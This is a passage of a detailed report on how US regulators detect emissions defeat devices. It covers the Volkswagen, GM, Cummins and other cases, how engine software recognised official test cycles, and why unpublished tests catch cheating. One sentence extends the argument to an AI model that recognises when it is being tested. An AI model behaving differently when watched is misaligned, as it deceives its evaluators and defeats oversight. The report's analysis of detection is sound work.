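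EPA states that its own tests and GM's both showed the excess, and it refers to the one-year and four-year tests that manufacturers must run. Some news reports, such as Fortune (2024), attributed the finding to EPA's testing alone. EPA does not explain whose results came first or what caused the difference. The case therefore shows that GM's own tests produced evidence against the company, but not that self-testing would have exposed the problem without EPA.

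The IUCP trigger would not have caught GM's excess carbon dioxide emissions, because under the current rules it covers only pollutants such as nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide. The excess of 10 per cent was also far below the trigger's 30 per cent threshold. Someone had to compare the in-use figures with GM's earlier reports, which may have taken a long time. The 2012 models would have been due for their first round of tests by about the end of 2013, more than ten years before the settlement.

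GM agreed to give up about 50 million metric tons of greenhouse gas credits, or 8.5 tons per vehicle, enough to offset an excess of about 42 grams per mile over 200,000 miles. Claims Journal's *GM to Pay $145.8 Million Penalty After U.S. Finds Excess Emissions* (2024) reports that GM also paid the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration $145.8 million, about $25 per vehicle, and lost more than 30.6 million fuel economy credits. The vehicles stayed on the road because, according to EPA, no repair was possible. AP's *GM to pay $146M in federal penalties* reports that GM maintained it had complied with the regulations.

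Manufacturers now collect less of this evidence. The earlier version of the rule, in Counsel Stack's *Manufacturer in-use verification testing requirements*, also required a highway test for vehicles subject to carbon dioxide standards, and checks on the batteries of electric cars and plug-in hybrids. EPA removed both requirements in February 2026, the month it rescinded its greenhouse gas standards. Companies still have to report carbon dioxide from the city cycle, so their data could show a similar gap, but EPA no longer has a carbon dioxide limit to enforce.

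## Defeat devices and the limits of a test known in advance

Manufacturers' tests and EPA's checks on them mostly follow the same published driving cycles, so a car that pollutes heavily only outside those cycles can pass both. Federal law bans the equipment that makes this possible, known as defeat devices. But most cars adjust their emission controls as conditions change, usually for good reasons, so the law has to distinguish acceptable adjustments from illegal ones.

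### What the law counts as a defeat device

The definition of a defeat device starts from the auxiliary emission control device (AECD). According to the eCFR, an AECD is any element of design that senses temperature, vehicle speed, engine speed, transmission gear, manifold vacuum "or any other parameter" to activate, modulate, delay or deactivate any part of the emission control system. An element of design can be software, a calibration, hardware or the result of several systems interacting.

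AECDs are common and mostly legal. Scientific American explained when the Volkswagen scandal broke that most cars use them to adjust emissions when the engine needs extra power to climb a steep hill or pull a heavy load.

An AECD is a defeat device if it makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that a driver could reasonably expect to meet in "normal vehicle operation and use", unless one of four exceptions applies:

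- The standard test cycles substantially include those conditions.
- The vehicle needs the device for protection against damage or accident.
- The device does no more than starting the engine requires.
- The device is only for emergency vehicles, which need it to avoid losing speed, torque or power when something is wrong with the emission controls.

Under the exception for conditions included in the test cycles, the extra pollution still counts toward the limit because the test measures it. The emergency exception dates from EPA's *Heavy-Duty Highway Program* (2012), a rule meant to keep ambulances and fire trucks from losing power on the way to a call.

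The exception for preventing engine damage gives manufacturers the most room for argument, because they know far more than the regulator about what would cause it. Europe has had trouble with similar exemptions. After Volkswagen's cheating came to light, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving, according to an article from the University of Michigan. About 90 per cent exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit. The manufacturers had not hidden their devices, which they claimed were exempt.

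The American definition of a defeat device does not depend on intent. The EPA Office of Inspector General notes that one can result from a poor design decision, or from engineers' failure to understand how parts of the engine and emission controls interact. EPA therefore requires manufacturers to disclose every auxiliary emission control device when they apply for a certificate. It treats an undisclosed device as illegal even if the device might have qualified for an exception.

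### Weak designs, hidden settings and test recognition

A car can pass in the laboratory but pollute on the road because its weak design happens to perform badly in conditions the test leaves out. Chrysler's 1975 cars, for example, polluted too much after ordinary servicing, although nothing in them switched the emission controls off.

In other cars, engineers knowingly use a setting that increases pollution in some conditions, usually in return for something customers want, such as smoother running or lower fuel consumption, and the company hides it from the regulator.

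A few cars have test recognition, software that detects when a test is under way and runs the emission controls fully only then.

If EPA adds the missing condition to its tests, the results will expose a weak design or a hidden setting, but they may not expose software that recognizes tests, because the manufacturer can program it to recognize the new cycle too.

Defeat devices are almost as old as emissions limits. EPA announced in 1972 that it would refuse to certify cars that had them, and the Inspector General lists 1973 enforcement cases against Chrysler, Toyota and General Motors. A 1974 case involved Volkswagen, which had failed to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars. Ford put illegal devices in 60,000 model-year 1997 vans.

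### General Motors and the climate control

In 1991 customers were complaining that Cadillacs with General Motors' 4.9-litre engine stalled. The company reprogrammed the engine computer to supply more fuel relative to air whenever the heating or cooling was on. The catalytic converter could not handle such a rich mixture, and carbon monoxide emissions rose to as much as 10 grams per mile, about three times the limit of 3.4.

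The official tests of the time did not cover driving with the climate control on, so the cars passed. He and Jin trace the discovery to a research project at EPA. Congress had told the agency in 1990 to make its tests more like real driving, and in the autumn of 1993 its engineers were trying out new test cycles on a Cadillac lent by General Motors. The car did well on the Federal Test Procedure but badly once the engineers turned on the air conditioning.

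General Motors argued that the rules on emissions outside the test were open to interpretation. Some observers added that a fault linked to air conditioning did little harm because carbon monoxide is mainly a winter problem, but this defence is weak because the engine also received the extra fuel when the heating was on. EPA's enforcement office then found records showing that the company's technicians had known about the effect on emissions and concealed it. In 1995 General Motors agreed to recall 470,000 cars and pay an $11 million penalty, at a total cost of about $45 million.

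This was a hidden setting. Stalling was a real problem, and the software responded to the climate control, not to signs of a test. But the official test never used the climate control, so the results were the same as if the software had recognised the test.

### Seven makers of truck engines

In 1998 the government settled with Caterpillar, Cummins, Detroit Diesel, Mack, Navistar, Renault and Volvo, which together had about 95 per cent of the American market for diesel truck engines. Software in their engines shut down the emission controls during ordinary highway driving to save fuel, but left them on in the laboratory. On the highway, the engines emitted nitrogen oxides at up to three times the limit.

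EPA again found the problem while doing research for a new rule. One of its engineers, Leo Breton, had invented an early portable emissions measurement system (PEMS), which could measure a vehicle's exhaust on the road. His colleagues fitted it to a couple of trucks, drove them around Virginia and saw that the emission controls were not working as expected. Around the same time, a competitor tipped off EPA about other makers' engines.

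The instrument measured emissions at two, three or even ten times the standard, but it was not accurate enough for a court case. EPA therefore required the manufacturers to bring in engines for laboratory tests. It ran them on the official cycle and then on slightly altered versions, and the results were very different. According to He and Jin, EPA thought a defeat device was the most reasonable explanation. The agency could withhold certificates for new engines, which gave it a strong position in the long negotiations that followed. The companies paid $83.4 million in penalties and spent more than $1 billion in total, including the cost of recalls and cleaner engines.

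The truck eng
ines' software falls between a hidden setting and test recognition. If it simply cut the emission controls at a steady highway speed, it resembled General Motors' program. But small changes to the test cycle would probably not have made such a large difference unless the manufacturers had fitted the software closely to the official test. The case was settled, so no court had to decide between the two.

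Routine checks had almost no chance of catching these engines. EPA was using nearly all its heavy-engine test equipment to develop new rules, and it ran few or no confirmatory tests before certifying engines.

### Volkswagen's diesels

Volkswagen's 2.0-litre diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2015 used one set of engine settings during emissions tests and another on the road. The road settings changed the timing of fuel injection. They also recirculated less exhaust through the engine, which lets more nitrogen oxides form. They cleaned the nitrogen oxide trap less often in cars that had one, and injected less urea in cars that used it to break the gases down. On the road, the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on model and type of driving.

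The people who first noticed the problem were studying how well the emission controls on American diesels worked in real driving, not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), which had been studying diesel emissions in several countries, took up the question in 2012 and commissioned West Virginia University to measure three cars on the road with portable equipment. The university's report doesn't name the models, but He and Jin identify them as a 2012 Volkswagen Jetta, a 2013 Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. CARB collaborated throughout and tested cars on the official cycles in its laboratory.

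Both Volkswagens considerably exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit on the road, while the BMW stayed well within it. The BMW's result made the Volkswagen results much harder to dismiss, because it showed that a diesel car could meet the limit in real driving and that the equipment wasn't just reading too high.

The study alerted EPA and CARB in May 2014. The agencies needed more than a year of further tests, led by CARB, to confirm that the cars had defeat devices. Volkswagen meanwhile blamed a technical fault that it said new software would fix, and in December 2014 it began a voluntary recall of about 500,000 cars, nearly 50,000 of them in California. A regulator that accepted this explanation might have closed the case once the recall began.

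On 6 May 2015, CARB began testing whether the new software worked on 2012 models that used urea. The cars were somewhat cleaner on the road than before, but their nitrogen oxide emissions were still much higher than expected, and exceeded the limit on some official test cycles.

CARB then ran a more controlled experiment. Its staff repeatedly drove the second phase of the Federal Test Procedure, which is 866 seconds of city driving with a warm engine. Nitrogen oxide emissions kept rising, even though the system for breaking them down was hot enough to keep them low. The new software injected more urea just after the engine started, but too little afterward to keep emissions down.

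Hills, weather and aggressive driving could not explain this, because the car was in a laboratory, driving part of the official schedule. The main difference from the official test was that the car ran longer, and few mechanical faults would appear only because of that.

CARB gave its results to Volkswagen and EPA on 8 July. Volkswagen suggested various technical causes, but none accounted for the readings. The agencies then told the company they would not approve its 2016 diesels until it explained the emissions properly and showed that the new cars did not have the same problem. On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to a defeat device. CARB (2015) records that date in a letter to the company and notes that Volkswagen repeated the admission at a congressional hearing on 8 October.

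The measurements had convinced the agencies that something was wrong, but Volkswagen did not disclose the cause for 16 months after the study appeared. It disclosed the cause only when it stood to lose a year's sales of new diesels.

EPA issued a formal notice of violation on 18 September, and CARB also sent the company a letter. CARB then used a new method of screening for defeat devices to test an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg, both with Volkswagen's larger 3.0-litre diesel engine. On 2 November the agencies alleged that these engines had a similar device, which allowed emissions of up to nine times the limit. According to CARB, Volkswagen and Audi officials soon told the agencies that the issues extended to every 3.0-litre diesel from model years 2009 to 2016.

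The scandal involved almost 600,000 vehicles in the United States and about 11 million worldwide. Volkswagen's settlement for the 2.0-litre cars was $14.7 billion, including about $10 billion to buy cars back from their owners. In January 2017 the company agreed to pay a further $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. By then, prosecutors had indicted six of its executives and employees.

### How software can tell a test from a road

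Computer scientists in Germany and California later reverse-engineered the software. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes the program in the engine control unit, the computer that runs the engine. Bosch supplied this unit to Volkswagen and other carmakers. The researchers found strong evidence that Bosch wrote the defeat device and that Volkswagen switched it on.

Contag and colleagues describe a defeat device as having one part that detects signs that no test is under way and another that changes how the engine runs. The software runs the car as if it were being tested until something rules that out. This default suits a cheat because a car wrongly treated as under test just runs cleanly and burns a little more fuel for a while, whereas a car wrongly treated as on the road fails in front of the regulator. They count the Cadillac as an early and very simple example,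 since an engine with the air conditioning on could not be in an official test.

Volkswagen's software used a variable called the "acoustic condition" to record whether the car seemed to be on an emissions test. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil, but the permitted ranges were so wide that almost any start would qualify. It detected tests mainly by comparing the distance the car had covered with the time elapsed. For each official test in its memory, it had two curves showing the least and the most distance a car on that test could have covered by each moment.

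Suppose a test schedule puts the car 3.5 miles from the start after ten minutes, and the software allows anything from 3 to 4. A driver who has taken a motorway and covered 8 miles by then cannot be following that schedule, so the software rules it out. Once it has ruled out every schedule, it switches to the road settings. This probably also explains the result of CARB's experiment, because a car that keeps repeating one phase will eventually stray from every complete test stored in the software.

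The oldest versions, from 2005, had no such curves. Versions from 2007 had five pairs and some from 2009 had seven. In December 2014, the month Volkswagen began its recall, four versions for the Passat also began to check the angle of the steering wheel, which a driver hardly needs to turn on rollers. Contag and colleagues don't say whether the recall installed these versions, but if the dates in the files are right, someone was improving the test recognition while the company was telling regulators about a technical fault.

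The researchers also found a cruder device in the Fiat 500X, a car sold in Europe. After the engine had run for 1,600 seconds, or nearly 27 minutes, a timer made the car clean its nitrogen oxide trap less often. This works because official tests end sooner. Fiat Chrysler had publicly denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test, and a timer does not strictly detect one. But Bosch's documents label one set of instructions "homologation", the industry's word for official approval of a car, and the other "real driving", which makes an innocent explanation difficult.

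Contag and colleagues then wrote a program to search for Volkswagen's curves automatically. It examined 926 versions of engine software and found potential defeat devices in 406. In at least 268 of these, the device could change how much exhaust the engine recirculated, and the team confirmed that it did so in 247. The team couldn't be certain that its technical documents were all authentic, because many came from car-tuning websites rather than from Bosch. It did check the key parts against the code.

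The paper also explains that the defeat device helped Volkswagen's particulate filter last longer. Recirculating exhaust reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs the filter. According to a complaint by the New York attorney general, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal load, but the rules required 120,000.

### Why more of the same test adds nothing

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a certain model has test recognition. An honest model passes the official test 95 per cent of the time. A model with test recognition switches to its clean settings and also passes 95 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the model is cheating after it has passed n times:

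(0.01 × 0.95ⁿ) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.99 × 0.95ⁿ) = 0.01

The term 0.95ⁿ cancels, so the probability of cheating stays at 1 in 100 whether the model passes once or a thousand times. A failure doesn't change it either, because both kinds of model are equally likely to fail.

Testing more cars does not help detect a defeat device, because every car in a test group can have the same software. Testing a thousand will then give the same misleading result as testing one. A larger sample does help find a defect such as a cracked part that affects one car in five, because it is more likely to include an affected car.

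Now suppose the regulator uses a test that the software does not recognise. An honest model still passes 95 per cent of the time, but a cheating model passes only 5 per cent of the time. The regulator learns more about cheating from one such test than from any number of official ones. A pass cuts the chance of cheating from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900, while a failure raises it to 16 per cent, which is enough to justify an investigation.

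Volkswagen's diesels fit this pattern. They were on sale from model year 2009, and the in-use verification programme (IUVP) required the company to test customers' cars on the official cycles. Volkswagen could have measured those cars honestly and still sent EPA years of misleading results. West Virginia University needed to test only three cars to find the problem because it used a different test.

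The argument applies only to test recognition. Repeated tests still catch worn catalysts, careless laboratories and invented data. The argument also assumes that the software recognises the test every time and that its clean settings keep emissions within the limit. This isn't always so. In CARB's results from May 2015, Volkswagen's cars exceeded the limit on some official cycles. A car with a defeat device can therefore fail an official test, but the engineers who see the result will naturally look for a broken part first.

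Nothing in the argument depends on engines, so it applies equally to an AI model that can recognise when someone is testing it.

### The case for a public test

Despite these problems, a regulator has reasons not to keep its tests secret, as Contag and colleagues acknowledge even though they are very critical of the present system. If the conditions are standard and public, an independent laboratory can repeat the test, and everyone can see that the regulator treats all companies alike.

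Manufacturers also need to know what they have to build. A company that fails a secret test can fairly object that it broke no stated requirement, and a court may agree. CARB lost its case over Toyota's leak monitors because the monitors did what the rule required in the laboratory, even though they worked badly on the road. Public laboratory tests also give more precise results than road tests, because traffic and weather make two road trips differ far more than two runs on the laboratory's rollers. It is hard to tell from a road test whether a car emits 29 milligrams per mile or 31.

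These are good reasons to set the limits with a public test, but a regulator can also use unpublished tests to check whether the emission controls work about as well outside the official cycles as on them. This check needs much less precision, at least when the car is emitting 10 to 40 times the limit.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2011) already allowed EPA to look for a defeat device by testing any car on driving cycles that could reasonably be expected in normal use. This was reasonably fair to manufacturers, who did not know which cycle EPA would choose but knew it could choose one. The manufacturer also has to justify a design that EPA decides to investigate. For heavy vehicles, for example, the same regulation requires it to show that the design does not weaken the emission controls outside the official test.

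The weakness of an unpublished test is that nobody has agreed in advance how large a difference counts as proof of cheating. A car that emits 20 per cent more on a windy hill than on the laboratory rollers is probably behaving normally. One that emits 50 per cent more might have a modest defeat device or just a poor design. Unpublished tests are therefore much better at exposing blatant cheating than slight cheating.

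A public test can also become a worse guide to what cars emit when nobody cheats. The Inspector General observed that the gap between emissions on the road and on the official test cycles tends to widen over time, because manufacturers optimise their cars for the cycles. Each of these adjustments may be legal.

### EPA's three reasons for missing Volkswagen

EPA gave its Inspector General three reasons for not detecting the fraud earlier: diesels were too small a share of the fleet to deserve extraordinary oversight, Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, and the agency relied on standard test cycles, which the software could recognise.

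The small number of diesels does very little to explain why regulators missed the software, because more tests on the standard cycles would not have exposed it. Closer oversight would have helped only if it had included a different kind of test.

Volkswagen's failure to disclose the software explains little, because a company that installs software to deceive a regulator will not describe it in an application. The duty to disclose still helps EPA learn of honest mistakes, and it gives the agency a violation that is fairly easy to prove once someone has found the device, as EPA did with General Motors. But EPA could not reasonably rely on it to reveal fraud. Volkswagen had broken the same rule in the 1970s, but that was too long ago to be much of a warning.

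EPA's reliance on standard cycles is enough to explain why it missed Volkswagen's device. EPA told the Inspector General it had no controls that could detect such a sophisticated device. That was true of its practice, but the regulations allowed it to test cars on other cycles, and it had discovered both the Cadillacs and the truck engines by doing something other than the official test. After 1998 it worked with CARB and the industry to add road measurements to the rules for heavy vehicles, but it kept relying on roller tests for cars. EPA can fairly reply that even outside experts had seen no clear sign of fraud at Volkswagen, but it had reason to try a different test occasionally without suspecting any particular company.

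Routine spot-checks uncovered none of the three schemes. EPA's researchers found the Cadillac and truck engine schemes while preparing new rules, and university researchers found Volkswagen's excess emissions while studying how well diesel controls worked. Nobody can tell from these cases how much cheating goes undetected, because all three schemes were eventually found. The regulators' ordinary powers became important later, when CARB's laboratory ruled out Volkswagen's excuses and the threat to withhold certificates made both Volkswagen and the truck engine makers give in.

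## Tests outside the standard driving cycles

A week after it publicly accused Volkswagen, EPA sent car makers a one-page letter. EPA (2015) told them to expect extra tests on the vehicles it called in before sale, under any conditions "that may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal operation and use". EPA did not describe the tests, which might delay approvals and put more miles on the test vehicles. On the same day, CARB notified the major manufacturers that their diesels would also face expanded tests.

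The regulations already gave EPA this power, but the agency began using it more often. Chris Grundler, who ran EPA's transportation office, told reporters "we are upping our game" (Cook, 2015, *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*).

### What the agencies added

EPA calls the extra work special testing. Its engineers alter the standard cycles, drive new, unpublished ones, and measure exhaust on the road with a portable emissions measurement system (PEMS). EPA told its Office of Inspector General in 2018 that it uses these methods before sale and on cars in use. CARB developed similar methods during the Volkswagen investigation and was using them routinely by January 2017, according to its *Fiat-Chrysler notified of violations of federal and California air quality regulations*.

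An altered cycle needs only the same rollers and analysers as a standard test, so it is about as precise, and engineers can compare the results directly. A road test is less precise, but it includes hills, wind and traffic. It is also harder for the car's software to detect, because all four wheels turn and the driver has to steer.

### Measuring exhaust on the road

To fit a PEMS, technicians attach a flow meter to the tailpipe and run a sampling tube to gas analysers in the boot or on a rack behind the car. A satellite receiver records the car's speed and position. The equipment calculates the mass of nitrogen oxides leaving the tailpipe each second:

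m = 1.59 × c × q

Here q is the exhaust flow in grams per second, and c is the share of the exhaust molecules that are nitrogen oxides. The factor 1.59 is the weight of a nitrogen dioxide molecule relative to an average exhaust molecule, because regulators count every nitrogen oxide molecule as nitrogen dioxide. Adding up the emissions from each second and dividing by the distance in miles gives grams per mile.

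Suppose a car travelling at 60 miles per hour produces 20 grams of exhaust a second, containing 10 parts per million of nitrogen oxides. It emits 0.32 milligrams of nitrogen oxides a second, or 19 milligrams per mile. If vibration or a change in temperature makes the analyser read 5 parts per million too high, the result rises to 29 milligrams per mile, a large error for a car with a limit of 30. But if the car emits 600 milligrams per mile, the concentration is about 315 parts per million, and the same error changes the result by less than 2 per cent.

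Laboratory analysers drift less than portable ones because they stay still at a steady temperature. The gap has narrowed as portable equipment has improved. When the European Union set long-term limits for road tests of cars in 2016, it let nitrogen oxide results exceed the laboratory limit by 50 per cent to allow for error in portable emissions measurement systems (PEMS). It has since cut that allowance to 10 per cent.

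A high reading on the road is not in itself a violation, however accurate the instrument, because the American limits for cars apply to the standard cycles. An EPA lawyer says in a briefing that special cycles have no emission standard but can show regulators that they need to ask questions (Meisenbach (2024), in *Cummins*).

### One change at a time

The basic method is to run a standard cycle, change one thing that should make little difference, and ask the manufacturer to explain any jump. Suppose EPA calls in the imaginary company's prototype from earlier sections and runs the city cycle three times. The results are 20, 21 and 22 milligrams per mile, so differences of a milligram or two mean nothing. EPA then tries four changes:

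| Change to the city cycle | What an engineer would expect | Result (mg/mile) |
|---|---|---|
| All speeds 5 per cent higher | Slightly more | 23 |
| Laboratory at 64°F instead of 75°F | Slightly more, from a colder start | 24 |
| Warm-engine phases in a different order | About the same | 21 |
| Twenty more minutes of the same driving, measured separately | Less, because the catalyst is already hot | 78 |

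The first three results are close to what the engineer expected. The fourth is nearly four times the standard figure, though it should have been lower. EPA then switches the engine off, restarts it immediately and repeats the same 20 minutes. If emissions fall to 20, a worn catalyst is an unlikely cause, because restarting the engine doesn't repair a catalyst. Software that counts the time since the engine started would explain both results.

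The jump could still have an innocent explanation, because some cars occasionally run hotter for a few minutes to burn soot out of a particulate filter, which raises their emissions. The company could show EPA the engine computer's record of when the filter was cleaned. EPA could also repeat the long test and see whether the jump comes at the same minute each time. A jump caused by cleaning should not, because the filter should need cleaning only when it is full.

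The company's description of its emission controls matters as much as the measurement. If the application lists a timer and explains why the engine needs it, EPA has to judge the explanation. Leaving a timer out of the application is a problem for the company even if the timer is harmless.

### What the new tests found

EPA credits its expanded tests with uncovering the devices in Volkswagen's 3.0-litre diesels, and then with three further cases.

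| Company | Vehicles | What first raised suspicion | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat Chrysler | About 100,000 diesel pickups and SUVs, model years 2014 to 2016 | Special tests, mainly in the laboratory | $305 million |
| Daimler | About 250,000 diesel vans and cars, 2009 to 2016 | Laboratory tests and written questions to the company | $875 million |
| Cummins | About 960,000 diesel pickups, 2013 to 2023 | A special cycle in the laboratory, on 2019 trucks | $1.675 billion |

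In January 2017 EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of hiding at least eight auxiliary emission control devices (AECDs) in its Ram 1500 and Jeep Grand Cherokee diesels. EPA's *Notice of Violation for Model Year 2014-2016 diesel light-duty vehicles* (2017) cites tests the Ann Arbor laboratory had run since the September 2015 letter. One device used a timer to stop recirculating exhaust. Another reduced recirculation based on the engine's estimated temperature and, combined with a third, weakened the emission controls at temperatures outside those of the official test. Engineers can expose such software by altering the laboratory cycle to run the car for longer or at a different temperature.

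Neither agency has said which test exposed Fiat Chrysler. CARB credits its enhanced procedures, which include road tests. The Inspector General reported in 2018 that PEMS had exposed defeat devices at other manufacturers. Fiat Chrysler is the only later case the audit names, so road measurements probably played some part.

Fiat Chrysler denied any violation at the time, Marsh reported in the trade magazine *Fleet Owner*. It settled the civil case in January 2019 and agreed to repair at least 85 per cent of the vehicles or pay a further penalty of $5.5 million for each percentage point it fell short. According to EPA's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles Clean Air Act Civil Settlement Information Sheet* (2019), the company also separated the staff who test its vehicles from those who design them. In 2022 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal conspiracy over the same diesels.

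The evidence is clearer for Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz, which settled in September 2020. EPA's *Daimler AG and Mercedes-Benz USA, LLC Clean Air Act Settlement FAQs* (2021) attributes the discovery to laboratory tests and information requests to the company. CARB's *Daimler settles high-emitting diesel violations* adds that CARB designed some of the methods for Daimler's vehicles and tested them in its laboratory at El Monte. The vehicles emitted several times the legal amount of nitrogen oxides, depending on the model. Their software varied so much that the company had to prepare 12 sets of repairs.

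Cummins, which makes the diesel engines in Ram's larger pickups, was one of the seven engine makers that settled in 1998. EPA and CARB ran a special cycle on a 2019 truck during certification, and questions about the results led them to defeat devices. These reduced the use of diesel exhaust fluid, the urea solution that owners have to refill. Further questioning led them to a different device in the 2013 to 2018 trucks. Late in the investigation, Cummins disclosed another auxiliary emission control device (AECD), which it had left unreported into model year 2023 and which did not increase emissions.

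CARB's *Cummins Settlement Frequently Asked Questions* gives a different account, in which CARB staff uncovered the devices by questioning Cummins and then obtained similar trucks to check its answers. EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes the discovery to inconsistent emissions in the Ann Arbor laboratory. The two accounts are compatible if the laboratory result prompted CARB's questions, which is the order Meisenbach gives. Cummins maintains that it has "seen no evidence that anyone acted in bad faith", The Drive reported.

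The older Cummins trucks show that a special testing program can miss defeat devices too. EPA had been running these tests since late 2015, yet it certified the 2017 and 2018 trucks, which had a defeat device. Either it did not run a special test on those trucks, or the test did not detect the device. A series of questions about a later model exposed it.

The penalties come to roughly $2,900 per vehicle for Fiat Chrysler, $3,500 for Daimler and $1,700 for Cummins, compared with about $83 for Hyundai and Kia. Neither agency says special tests exposed Hino's undisclosed devices.

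EPA also says extensive tests have shown that the vast majority of manufacturers comply in all types of normal driving. It doesn't say how many tests were run or how many vehicles failed, so an outsider can't work out how common cheating is.

### Two audits by the Inspector General

The title of the 2018 audit includes the phrase "reasonable assurance of fraud detection". From March 2017 to February 2018, the auditors checked EPA's programme for cars and light trucks against the federal government's general standards for internal controls. They concluded that the controls were effective.

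They confirmed that EPA was doing more special tests and PEMS tests, and that those tests had caught another manufacturer. Outside experts told them that special testing was the main control the agency needed against defeat devices. The staff they interviewed felt free to report problems, and none described pressure to rush an approval. The laboratory held an international accreditation and had audited about 30 per cent of its own tests in fiscal year 2017.

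The audit also contains seven recommendations. EPA eventually agreed to all of them, with these dates:

- Define measures of the programme's performance (March 2021).
- Write a formal risk assessment (December 2019).
- Write internal procedures for special testing (June 2019).
- Track compliance problems formally, including how staff found each one (December 2018).
- Produce regular reports from state inspections and remote sensing (done in April 2018).
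- Close unneeded email inboxes (done in March 2018).
- Agree with CARB on how to share information (September 2019).

The auditors recommended written procedures partly because they worried that EPA might drop special testing when its budget was tight if no document required it. EPA replied that it would have to work out how to write procedures for tests that are "non-standard by definition". On the last recommendation, EPA first refused a general agreement with CARB, then accepted a narrower version that clarified what existing rules let the two agencies share.

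The verdict of "effective" deserves less weight than it seems to. The auditors did not examine EPA's controls from before the Volkswagen discovery, so they could not measure how much the new tests had improved detection. EPA also had no comprehensive measures of success, as the auditors acknowledged in their first recommendation. They could establish that special tests had caught some cheating, but not what share of it EPA had caught.

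The Cummins case is a real example of this problem. Ram's large pickups fall under the programme the auditors were examining. When the auditors published their conclusion in May 2018, hundreds of thousands of those trucks were on the road with a defeat device that EPA had not yet found.

A second audit, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Demonstrates Effective Controls for Its On-Road Heavy-Duty Vehicle Compliance Program* (2019), covers large trucks and buses. It reaches the same general conclusion and makes eight recommendations, but its details are more worrying. EPA did little testing of heavy engines from 2012 to 2016. The auditors attribute this to the work on Volkswagen, which used the same staff and PEMS units. That can explain only part of the gap, because EPA did not learn of Volkswagen's emissions until May 2014.

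The audit also shows that on-road testing is not enough if the manufacturer knows exactly which driving counts. After the 1998 settlements, EPA set "not-to-exceed" on-road limits for diesel trucks, and manufacturers now use PEMS to test customers' vehicles against them. The limits don't apply at some temperatures and altitudes, and they apply only while the engine stays within a certain range of speeds and loads for at least 30 seconds, so a delivery truck in heavy traffic might work all day without producing a result that counts.

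Outside experts told the auditors that manufacturers can program engines around this zone, and that most driving happens outside it. EPA had known about the weakness since 2004. In December 2022 it adopted a rule to replace the zone with limits that cover much more of a truck's driving, starting with model year 2027.

### Proving a case without a published limit

When a special cycle has no limit, EPA usually argues that the manufacturer's violation was selling a vehicle different from the one it described. A certificate covers only vehicles that match the application, so each sale of a car with undisclosed software is a violation. EPA used this argument against Fiat Chrysler in its first notice, while it was still investigating whether the eight devices were defeat devices. It did not need to show that the cars exceeded a limit on any particular test.

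This approach depends on the American duty to disclose. The European definition of a defeat device has effectively the same exceptions as the American one, but according to ICCT (2016), the two systems differ in their rules for claiming those exceptions and their penalties for hiding a device.

To prove that a vehicle has a defeat device, EPA relies on the manufacturer's duty to justify its design, so regulators don't have to specify a figure in advance. They can point to a jump from 21 to 78 and wait for the manufacturer to give an engineering reason.

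EPA has published something close to an emissions limit for temperatures between those of its standard tests. Laboratories run the ordinary city test at 68°F or above and the cold test at about 20°F, with an upper bound of 25°F. A company could weaken the emissions controls in between, where neither test applies. The rule, in J. J. Keller's (2025) version, sets a guideline for these temperatures by drawing a straight line between the two standards. If the carbon monoxide limit were 1 gram per mile at 68°F and 10 grams at 25°F, the guideline at 46.5°F, halfway between, would be 5.5 grams. If a car's result is bad enough, EPA presumes that it has a defeat device unless the manufacturer shows another cause. Regulators could extend this approach to other conditions that vary smoothly, such as speed or the steepness of a hill, though it would be harder where several conditions change at once.

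EPA also has to measure the harm, and the standard is a poor baseline for that because even a compliant truck emits more when climbing a hill than on the official cycle. In the Cummins case, the company's consultant drove trucks on agreed routes with a PEMS, once with the illegal software and once with the repaired version. If the first run gives 900 milligrams per mile and the second gives 300, the illegal software adds 600 milligrams per mile, or 90 kilograms over 150,000 miles. A PEMS that reads 10 per cent too high would give 990 and 330, so the illegal software would still appear to triple emissions.

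The comparison understates the original software's harm if the repair is mediocre. If the repaired truck emitted 500 instead of 300, the measured excess would shrink from 600 to 400. The agencies guard against this by testing and approving the repair themselves.

Fiat Chrysler, Daimler and Cummins all settled their civil cases, so no court had to decide how much a special test proves on its own. A company whose emissions rose modestly on such a test, and which had a plausible engineering reason for the increase, might well win in court.

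### How long an unpublished test stays secret

EPA says it constantly adjusts its protocols "in ways that manufacturers cannot anticipate". It has to, because a manufacturer can learn something about the protocol from each test. The manufacturer owns the prototype and can see from the added mileage how far EPA drove it. If the company leaves its own data logger running, it can reconstruct the cycle second by second. When EPA asks about a strange result, the company also learns which conditions caught the agency's attention.

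Staff could also reveal the special tests, since car companies have reason to hire the people who know them best. The Inspector General noted that the office had conflict-of-interest rules and low turnover, which reduce that risk. The auditors also suggested guidance that would explain the general scope of the tests to manufacturers without revealing the methods.

A manufacturer that cheats gains little from learning one secret cycle if EPA can easily make another. For example, if engineers could choose from five starting temperatures, five adjustments to the speeds and six orders for the phases of a cycle, they would have 150 combinations. The Volkswagen software that researchers examined stored at most seven pairs of curves for recognising official tests. Curves loose enough to match all 150 combinations would also match a good deal of ordinary driving, so the car would run cleanly for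 much of its time on the road.

But software can also detect that a vehicle is in a laboratory without recognizing the test cycle. If the steering wheel never moves, for example, the software can run the emission controls fully on any cycle, even an unpublished one. Only a road test would be likely to catch that kind of device. Laboratory tests could catch the devices at Fiat Chrysler, Daimler and Cummins because those devices responded to conditions such as time, temperature and load, which engineers can vary on rollers.

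The Cummins settlement requires the company to screen its own 2026 to 2028 models for defeat devices with a new special cycle, which imitates the PEMS route on laboratory rollers. EPA gets repeatable results at the company's expense but deliberately gives up some secrecy, because Cummins now knows that cycle as well as it knows the official ones.

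## Staff, laboratories and money

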